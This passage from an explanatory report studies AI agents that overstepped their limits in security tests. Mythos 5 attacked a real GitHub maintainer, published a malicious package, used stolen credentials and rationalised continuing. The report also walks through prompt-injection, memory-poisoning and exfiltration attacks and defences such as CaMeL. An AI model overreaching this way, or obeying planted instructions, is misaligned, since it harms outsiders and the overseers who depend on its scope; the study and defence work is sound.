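An agent in a security exercise is supposed to break into systems, so how to judge Mythos 5's behavior depends largely on whether it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. AISI initially called the evidence mixed. The model's reasoning included the sentence "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", yet it continued to act as though the maintainer were part of the test.

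*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this question for AISI. Long runs outgrow a model's context, so the harness periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and removed language that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model inventing the results of its tool calls so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

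After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 in place it still prepared or launched an attack in every sample. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked after answering that an attack would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

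The researchers also looked at how the models argued that the maintainer was simulated. They judged 15 arguments clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the target was planted, though many human programmers keep such a file. It argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be the intended one, which assumes the conclusion. It also cited the date, 2026, as a sign of fakery. Every invalid argument favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and they think the motive was to complete the task.

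In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reached a similar view of four of its own incidents, in which a misconfiguration had left Claude models with internet access although the models had been told in their prompts that they had none. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new packages, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of the machines to enter a company's live database. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents known by then as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. It now writes that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

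Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its steps. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly when it had no plan to protect. Anthropic also stopped the run at many points and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to publishing the package, the model often agreed that they might, but it agreed much less often as the work went on. When Anthropic posed the question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

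Mythos 5 did respond to some corrections. A reminder of the task's scope stopped the agent 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when three turns of the agent's own work came in between. A line in a tool result stating outright that the host was live and on the public internet ended attempts to publish by the original route, although in 22% of those replays the agent looked for a simulated way to publish. These results may also explain why 16 facts in AISI's summaries had so little effect, since the summaries described an attack already under way. The agent's momentum seems to have influenced it more than the truth about the maintainer, wherever that truth was in the context.

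### What overreach shows about a model's goals

Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, mainly blames the test. After reading the exact prompt, which AISI published, he concluded that the models had broken no rules but had found loopholes by following its literal wording. His argument has considerable merit. AISI asked for a break-in, left the internet open, wrote no rule about outsiders and in some runs sent a prompt that made the task look unsolvable. The missing filters also matter, because Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5, a sister model, would have blocked all three of the incidents it tested, out of four.

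The prompt and the filters cannot explain the differences between models, however. A filter determines whether a harmful request goes through, but the model still has to produce the request. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed AISI's run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The defective prompt was therefore only part of the cause.

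Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the incident was a one-off. They wrote 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated target, and gave every agent a summary of failed attempts at the start. They counted how often the agents tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
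| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered an attack, but obstacles were the main reason GPT-5.5 did not, so its result is much weaker evidence of restraint. The newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, noted that they might be in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated in 89% of its runs, so it is hard to say how it would act against a real outsider.

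On the whole, this evidence fits learned shortcut-taking best. Järviniemi and colleagues propose that training may favour models whose reasoning settles on whatever conclusion lets the task continue, whether or not the evidence supports it. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they could not see how the developers had trained the models. Anthropic could see how its own models were trained, and it found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning in its records of reinforcement learning, but this reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and extra alignment training reduced it. These findings count against the simplest version of the explanation, in which training steadily rewards self-serving reasoning. They are weaker evidence about plain persistence, the other half of the explanation, because Anthropic tracked only the reasoning.

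A more alarming interpretation is that overreach is an early sign of goals that conflict with what people want. The AISI agent lied to a stranger, hid evidence of its actions and considered taking on a new identity, and METR's catalogue includes concealment by other agents. Yet the concealment AISI describes was aimed at the maintainer and GitHub, which were obstacles to the agent getting its flag. In its own incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. Its scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access found no other case as serious.

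The dispute is partly about what to call the conduct. AISI and Anthropic both call it misaligned while attributing it to the task. A model that puts finishing an exercise above a stranger's interests has its priorities wrong, even if it has no aims of its own. However, an agent that overreaches only to finish a task should stop once it has finished, or once a clear and recent instruction rules the route out, while an agent with its own aims might behave well on every assigned task until misbehaving served those aims. The absence of stray goals in a few incidents is therefore only weak evidence that agents lack such aims, though there is no positive evidence that they have them.

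### The suspicion of publicity

Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some commentators have questioned whether the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new products. The companies do benefit when people think their models are highly capable. But Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) notes that the victim of the OpenAI attack disclosed it first, on 16 July. OpenAI followed the next week. AISI sells no models, and its account reflects badly on itself. GitHub also confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service.

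People's interests don't reliably predict whether they believe the Hugging Face attack was real. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that people dismissed the attack too readily, and its author discloses a fiancé at Anthropic. But Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, also treats the attack as real in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* and expects more like it. Suspicion of people's motives is more useful as a reason to want outside investigators than as an explanation of what happened.

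### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If badly specified tests were the only cause of overreach, it should disappear when the task is solvable, the scope is explicit and the agent sees the limit just before it acts. In the replays, it appears to drop sharply but not disappear. If agents overreach because they have learned to take shortcuts, overreach should rise as tasks get harder, occur in ordinary office work as well as security exercises, and fall when developers remove training tasks with exploitable scores or reward honest reports of failure. The prediction about office work remains largely untested, because nearly all the controlled evidence so far comes from security exercises, where attacking something is the job.

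If a model had goals of its own, they would show in actions that do nothing for the task, such as keeping access after the work is done, hiding from the developer when no obstacle requires it, or pursuing the same end across unrelated assignments. A model's explanations are poor evidence of whether it has such goals, as Anthropic's retreat from its July account shows. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal state gave only weak hints that Mythos 5's writing was more confident than its internal representations.

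The training records would be the most direct evidence of why the models attacked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR asked for independent investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar conduct. METR also suggested ablation, in which developers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. If models trained without exploitable tasks stopped attacking outsiders when given impossible exercises, that would be strong evidence that shortcut-taking explains the attacks. Otherwise, there would have to be another explanation.

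## When an agent follows instructions from the wrong person

The agents that attacked outsiders in AISI's tests were working on a task AISI had set, but an agent can also do harm by faithfully carrying out a task that a stranger set. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the stranger needs no password or access to the company's systems, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call the injection indirect when the instructions are in outside material the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or the result of a tool call. In a direct injection, the person talking to the agent types the instructions.

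Attackers were behind few of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, but *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at agents.

### One input for instructions and data

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The company's standing instruction and a stranger's email are both in that sequence, with no separate channel for commands, and the model computes its next output from all of it. The harness can label an email as outside material, but the label is only more text in the same sequence.

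Developers train models to favour the operator's instructions over conflicting ones from users or third parties, an approach the Frontier Model Forum calls an instruction hierarchy. This makes models less likely to obey a stranger, but they must still work out from the text itself which instructions to obey, and attackers exploit that. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which some entrants wrapped new instructions in the markers that normally enclose the operator's own. Others copied the style of the model's private reasoning to make the forbidden action look already approved.

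Databases have a similar weakness. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, the visitor can type in a command and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. This does not work for the invoice agent, because it reads emails partly to find out what to do next. The amount in an invoice, for example, is supposed to affect the next tool call. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues conclude in *Agents of Chaos* that prompt injection is a structural feature of such systems, not a fixable bug. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has also admitted that the problem may never be fully solved.

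### The stranger's email

Suppose an email, apparently from the paper merchant, reaches the accounts mailbox. The sender claims that the merchant has changed banks and gives a new account number. The sender then tells "the accounts assistant" that the supplier record is out of date, that the clerk has approved the change, and that the assistant should use the new details for all open orders without raising a query. The merchant's real invoice for £1,840 arrives the next morning.

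On its first run, the model requests the unread mail, and the harness returns both messages. On its second, it requests the merchant's record and gets the old account number. The context now holds two account numbers and a plausible explanation of why they differ. If the model acts on the explanation, its next tool call sends £1,840 to the stranger. The harness carries out the call because the payment tool accepts any account number, and the agent tells the clerk that the merchant has been paid. The lookup tool only reads records, so the agent may be unable to change the merchant's bank details as the stranger wants, but it can still send the stranger the money by entering the new number in the payment.

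The email contains a false statement, that the merchant has changed banks, and an instruction to use the new account and ask nobody. A model that ignored all instructions in emails could still act on the false statement, because the agent reads its mail to learn such things. So even a perfect defence against prompt injection would leave the company exposed to ordinary fraud, which criminals used on clerks long before there were agents. A careful clerk guards against it by phoning the merchant on the number already on file.

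### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long called a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning that someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to a protected directory where it keeps usage records. The directory also holds a billing file that users have no right to change. When a user gives that file's name as the place to save the compiler's output, the compiler overwrites the bills. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the confused deputy among the weaknesses of agents that use several tools.

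A stranger cannot pay money out of a company's account, because the bank would refuse. An agent that follows the stranger's instructions can, and because its credentials are valid, checking them more strictly would not help. A compiler can avoid the same problem by opening each file with the permissions of the user who made the request. This is hard with a language model, because a tool call does not record whose words led to it. A request to pay £1,840 contains an amount, an account number and a reference, but does not show that the account number came from a stranger. Some designs track the origin of each value outside the model, so the harness can refuse such a payment.

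### The lethal trifecta

The Frontier Model Forum describes a rule of thumb that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". An agent is in serious danger of leaking private data when it has access to that data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. The untrusted content can carry an attacker's instructions, and outside communication gives the agent a way to send the data out. If one of the three is missing, an injection may still succeed, but the attacker can't use it to extract the data.

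Each condition is also a large part of what makes an agent useful. Some developers let an agent browse the web logged out of the user's accounts. Without that private data, it can compare hotel prices but not change the user's booking. Limiting untrusted content might mean reading mail only from known senders, but the agent would then miss a new customer's first enquiry, and a known sender can still forward a stranger's text. Limiting where the agent can send information might mean that it writes only to approved addresses, or that it leaves drafts for a person to send, in which case that person has to handle every message.

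The way out for data is the hardest of the three to close, because so many ordinary features can carry data. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack in which the description of a calendar invitation contained instructions for Gemini, Google's assistant. When the user asked an ordinary question about the week's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event. In many companies' settings the attacker could read that event, so the data could leak without any email being sent. The security firm Miggo found the flaw, and the attack no longer works.

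A partial fix can fail, as one did with ChatGPT. Hidden instructions in an email had made ChatGPT attach stolen data to the end of a web link, so OpenAI barred it from altering links. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains how Zvika Babo, of the security firm Radware, got round this. Babo's email supplied a set of finished links, one for each character, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them in order. OpenAI fixed this in December 2025. Even the invoice agent, which cannot send email, could leak a few words through the reference field of a payment.

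The rule also covers only data theft. The stranger can divert £1,840 without seeing any private data, as long as the agent reads untrusted content and has a payment tool. An agent that cannot send messages can still delete files.

### Memory, skills and hired services

An attack that plants a false note in an agent's memory needs to succeed only once, because the agent keeps using the note. Radware's attack could plant a command in ChatGPT's memory and could also spread through the user's inbox like a worm, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* reports ten attempts to plant false memories in Claude Opus 4.7. Five succeeded, although in all ten the model's reasoning either identified a possible injection or questioned whether to save the information.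 Recognising a possible problem did not reliably stop the model, just as Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer after answering that the attack would do harm.

Skills make it harder to separate trusted text from untrusted text. A skill is a package of instructions, code templates and other resources that teaches an agent a procedure. The user installs it on purpose and the agent is supposed to follow it, but its author may be a stranger. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) used software to narrow 175,891 skills from two public marketplaces to 1,799 suspicious ones, then sampled 263, and human experts checked each one. Of these, 139 are malicious. The other 124 are dangerous only in some contexts, for instance when the agent trusts the skill so much that it goes beyond what the user asked for. Each skill comes with an ordinary task that an agent can complete safely, and a sandbox with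 fake credentials and imitation services.

Liu and colleagues tested 15 combinations of harness and model. The share of cases in which agents took the unsafe action ranged from 17%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, to 53%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI. Opus 4.6 warned the user about the risk in 78% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%. Some agents warned the user but took the unsafe action anyway, or warned only after taking it. A language model judged the runs. None of the models tested is as recent as Opus 5 or GPT-5.6.

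Companies, as well as criminals, can send agents instructions they shouldn't follow. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (December 2026) reported that the Chinese cloud provider had been sending AI agents prompts that sought their operating instructions and data from the local machine. Alibaba Cloud said this was part of its measures against abuse and promised to stop.

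### Live agents and people who were not their owners

*Agents of Chaos* is the fullest study of agents that take messages from many people at once. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six agents, each with an owner, and gave them email accounts, stored memory, command-line access and places on Discord, a chat service. Some ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. In most of the failures, the agents helped people who had no right to instruct them.

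A system error lost an email from a researcher who was not the agent's owner. The researcher blamed the agent, told it that time was running out, and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent sent a list of 124, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent refused to give out the Social Security number in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked for the email itself.

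In a third attack, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the agent's owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent compared account IDs and refused. In a new private channel, where the agent had no record of that exchange, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access.

In the most elaborate attack, a researcher persuaded an agent to co-write a "constitution" for its chat server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the text, then added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. One holiday told the agent to manipulate other agents into shutting down. The agent refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instruction after each refusal until the agent complied. The agent also shared the link with another agent without being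 asked, which gave the researcher a second possible victim.

Many attacks failed. One agent refused more than 14 variations on instructions disguised as configuration changes or official tags, as well as instructions in encoded text and in an image. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both rejected the email, but their check was weak because they asked for confirmation from the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the warning were true.

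Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples, so their study gives no failure rates. They also let untrusted people talk to agents directly, against the advice for OpenClaw, the software they used. A company that followed the advice would avoid many of these failures, though not those caused by instructions sent by email.

### Attack competitions

Competitions do measure how often attacks succeed. Zou and colleagues report on one that the security firm Gray Swan ran for a month in spring 2025, with AISI among the sponsors. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, for $171,800 in prizes. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk told to look up only the current user's records, and the attackers tried to obtain someone else's.

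The entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of them successful, and attacks worked against every model for every kind of target behaviour. Indirect attacks, which put instructions in text the agent fetched, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks by the person talking to the agent. The gap was widest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action, at 36.8% against 4.2%. Zou and colleagues found that larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

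*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test that used only indirect attacks and usually required that the agent's final message show no sign of the attack. In one scenario, a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent mail. The user sees nothing wrong with the summary and misses the deadline. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

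Entrants could read the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. An attacker who corresponds with an agent for weeks could adjust to its replies. The competition is now held regularly, and the AI developer Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), counts six rounds up to August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a bounty for attacks on harnesses in real use.

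### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Developers now publish prompt injection results in their models' system cards, and the results have improved quickly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Gray Swan benchmark results from Anthropic's July system card. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

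| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The Decoder reports that Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. A commentary on a later system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports further improvement against indirect injection.

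The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and attempts are independent, then

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − s)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, evidently because attempts are not independent and some scenarios withstand many more of them than others. Still, an attacker who made 100 attempts was more likely than not to succeed. Attackers can also spread their attempts across many targets. If Opus 5's 2% carried over to real mailboxes, which no test has shown, a criminal who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 companies would get into about 20.

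A test with a fixed set of attacks is an even weaker guide to how an agent would fare against such a person. The attacks were written against earlier models, and developers can train new models to resist them or similar ones, so a score of zero may only mean that the defence works against the attacks in the test. Somebody who sees an attack fail writes a different one, as the researcher with the constitution did. Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier work in which adaptive attacks easily beat defences that had reported an attack success rate of 0%.

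How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical desktop, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

OpenAI trained its own adaptive attacker, a model called GPT-Red, to find injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate as about 0.05% against GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% in OpenAI's indirect tests. The weakness that Zou and colleagues measured in 2025 has shrunk, but attacks hidden in text the agent fetches still succeed more often than direct ones.

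### When the rightful user asks for harm

Suppose the accounts clerk tells the invoice agent to pay a fake supplier that the clerk owns. Because the request comes from the right person through the right channel, neither an identity check nor a perfect separation of instructions from data would flag it. Whether the agent refuses depends on the model's judgement of the request itself. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call attempts to get a model to violate its safety policies "jailbreaking", and distinguish them from prompt injection, in which the model treats an attacker's content as instructions.

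Zou and colleagues' medical clerk falls between the two. The user may use the agent but has no right to another patient's records, so knowing who is speaking is enough to tell that the request should be refused. A lookup tool that returned only the current user's records would prevent the breach whatever the model did. The embezzling clerk, however, has the authority to order payments, so the company would need a second person to approve them.

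AgentHarm, an early benchmark by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, tests whether agents will carry out malicious requests. It covers agents that call tools but not coding or computer use, according to Dziemian and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, and nobody updates it with new tasks. Current results come mainly from developers. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests in ordinary chat somewhat more often. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles agentic requests for help with fraud or violent attacks more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and likewise high-severity cases in which only the wider context reveals the danger.

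An agent that refuses harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones, because the two often look the same. A company's security tester and a burglar may both ask an agent to find a way into a server. A model can therefore become safer on one measure simply by becoming less helpful. According to Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests with Claude Code, but it also turned down more legitimate ones.

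Harmful users, like prompt injectors, succeed more often when they keep trying. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, using software to generate the attacks. Disguising a request by a fixed method, such as obscuring its wording, almost never worked. The strongest adaptive method, which kept searching for new approaches to the same request, got Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of the requests.

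## Limits enforced outside the model

Training and instructions make agents more reliable and harder to fool, but both work by shaping the model's output, which can vary between runs. A limit enforced outside the model applies to the tool call instead. The harness, or the service that receives the call, checks the request and rejects it if it breaks a rule, whatever text led the model to make it.

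A rule enforced by the surrounding software can prevent an action even when the model fails to follow the instructions in its prompt. The assistant that deleted more than 200 emails after losing an instruction could not have deleted any if its login had allowed it only to read mail.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger a consequential action. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so it recommends restricting what each agent can do.

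A fair test of a limit assumes that the model has already failed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by inserting the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one. Most published tests instead credit the limit for attacks that the model itself resists. For example, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their benchmark without any outside defence, so a limit tested there with only that model would have appeared to stop every attack even if it did nothing.

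### Basic limits

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. A payment login that can pay only accounts on the supplier register would stop the invoice agent from paying a stranger, whether the cause was a misread name, a shortcut or a planted instruction. Least privilege is the broadest of the basic limits because it removes the agent's ability to take the action. The PocketOS deletion shows how hard it is to get right, since the company did not know that its web-domain token could also delete storage. Least privilege also does little when the task itself requires the dangerous permission, as when an agent's job is to delete old files.

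A sandbox confines the effects of an agent's actions to an isolated computing environment. This suits coding agents because a mistaken command destroys only a copy. A sandbox contains overreach only if its builder blocked every route out. The agents in the AI Security Institute's tests reached real people through their sandbox's open internet connection, without having to break out. When an agent follows a stranger's instructions, a sandbox protects the computer but not the data inside the sandbox. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that if a sandbox allows outgoing email, a planted instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. The agent's work also has to leave the sandbox eventually, along with any faults in it.

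Network restrictions limit which addresses an agent can contact and what it can send them. They mainly protect against data theft and overreach that involves outsiders. If the institute's agents had been able to download tools but not post anything, they could not have submitted malicious code to GitHub. But an agent can also leak data by reading pages, as when ChatGPT spelled out a secret by opening a series of ready-made links. Network restrictions do little to prevent ordinary mistakes, which mostly damage systems the agent is supposed to reach.

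A spending cap limits the size of a loss from any cause but does not make a loss less likely. With a cap of £10,000 in any seven days, the invoice agent can lose at most £40,000 in the four weeks between two checks of the accounts. If the cap instead reset every Monday, the agent could send £10,000 on Sunday and another £10,000 the next morning. Caps can also apply to other actions, and a limit of 20 deletions an hour would have saved most of the emails that the assistant deleted.

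Delays and undo buttons also apply to every cause of harm, but they help only if somebody notices in time. A company could hold each payment for 24 hours, but somebody would have to review the held payments every day, because the merchant would not complain about a missing £1,840 for weeks. Tallam and Miller propose stricter rules for actions that are harder to reverse. Reading public or openly shared data would need only a basic check, a change within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if it used untrusted data, and a wire transfer or an outgoing email would need full checks and strong approval.

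None of these limits removes the confused deputy problem. Even a list of permitted accounts doesn't help if the company has to pay suppliers who are not yet on it. In that case, the software has to record where each value came from.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this by keeping the model that plans the work away from the text that strangers write. It builds on an earlier idea by the software developer Simon Willison, who proposed splitting an agent into two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describe how it works:

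1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted version of the programming language Python. It has not read any emails or web pages, so nothing in them can add a step to the program.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, makes the tool calls. It stores the results as variables that the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, such as the amount on an invoice, it calls a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools, and it must return its answer in a fixed form, such as a number or an email address.
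4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

The last two steps are needed because splitting the models is not enough. Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder. The planning model correctly writes a program that opens the email, extracts the address, and sends the reminder. But the quarantined model extracts the address from text that a stranger may have written, so the stranger can supply a different one. The attack changes a value passing through the program (its data flow) but not the program's steps (its control flow). CaMeL's labels show that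 the address came from an email, and the policy can then refuse to send to it or ask the user first.

### The invoice agent under a policy

For the invoice agent, the planning model might write this program:

```
invoice = read_mail(message_id)
claim   = quarantined_model("supplier name and amount", invoice)
record  = look_up_supplier(claim.supplier)
order   = record.open_order
if order exists and claim.amount == order.amount:
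    pay(account=record.account, amount=order.amount)
```

The program pays the amount on the company's own order, after checking that the email agrees with it. The company then attaches a policy to the payment tool:

```
deny   if the account is not the one on the register for this supplier
deny   if the supplier has no open order for this amount
ask    if the amount is over £5,000
allow  otherwise
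```

The interpreter enforces the policy even if the planning model writes a program that skips the check for an open order. Paying an order closes it, so a second payment fails. The table shows how the agent would handle eight situations.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| A stranger's email gives a new account number for the merchant | Blocked |
| The model picks a supplier with a similar name | Blocked, unless that supplier has an open order for the same amount |
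| The agent tries to pay an invoice that has no order, to clear the mailbox | Blocked |
| A genuine invoice is for £6,200 | Waits for the clerk |
| Planted text makes the quarantined model misreport the amount | No payment, so the merchant waits |
| The merchant bills for 40 boxes and delivers 30 | Paid |
| The merchant raises a false invoice against a real order | Paid |
| A fraudster persuades the clerk to change the register | Paid to the fraudster |

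In the last three cases, every value comes from the right place and every check passes, because labels show where a value came from but not whether it is true. A rule that requires a delivery record before payment would catch the merchant who delivered 30 boxes, if somebody had counted them, but not a supplier who charges too much for what the company ordered.

The company's policy also needs an exception that lets an email choose among registered suppliers. The email determined which supplier record the program opened, so under the strictest tracking, everything in the record depends on a stranger's text and the interpreter would block every payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses the term endorsement for deliberately relabeling an untrusted value as trusted in this way. The risk is small when the value can only be one of a few options. With 200 suppliers on the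 register, the choice can pass on at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information from the email. The email can affect which supplier the company pays, but it can't add a new account number.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, Slack (a workplace chat service), travel and office work, plus a set of planted instructions. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks under its strict policy. Other researchers later reran the tests with policies switched on and got much lower figures. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports results for the 21 Slack tasks.

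| Tasks | Model | Completed, policies off | Completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 28.6% |
| Slack | GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 23.8% |

CaMeL performed similarly on the full benchmark in *SecureClaw* (2026), where it completed 29 of the 97 tasks and none of the 629 attacks succeeded. The paper presents a rival system, which completed 59 tasks, and its researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their setup, but the three reruns agree closely enough that the loss in completed tasks is clearly large. CaMeL also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, it needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as an undefended agent on the median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

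The planning step can lower task completion on its own, apart from any effect of the label checks. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. It fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data, so the agent could not add a step when a result showed that it needed one. The smaller drop for stronger models suggests that better planning can recover some of the loss.

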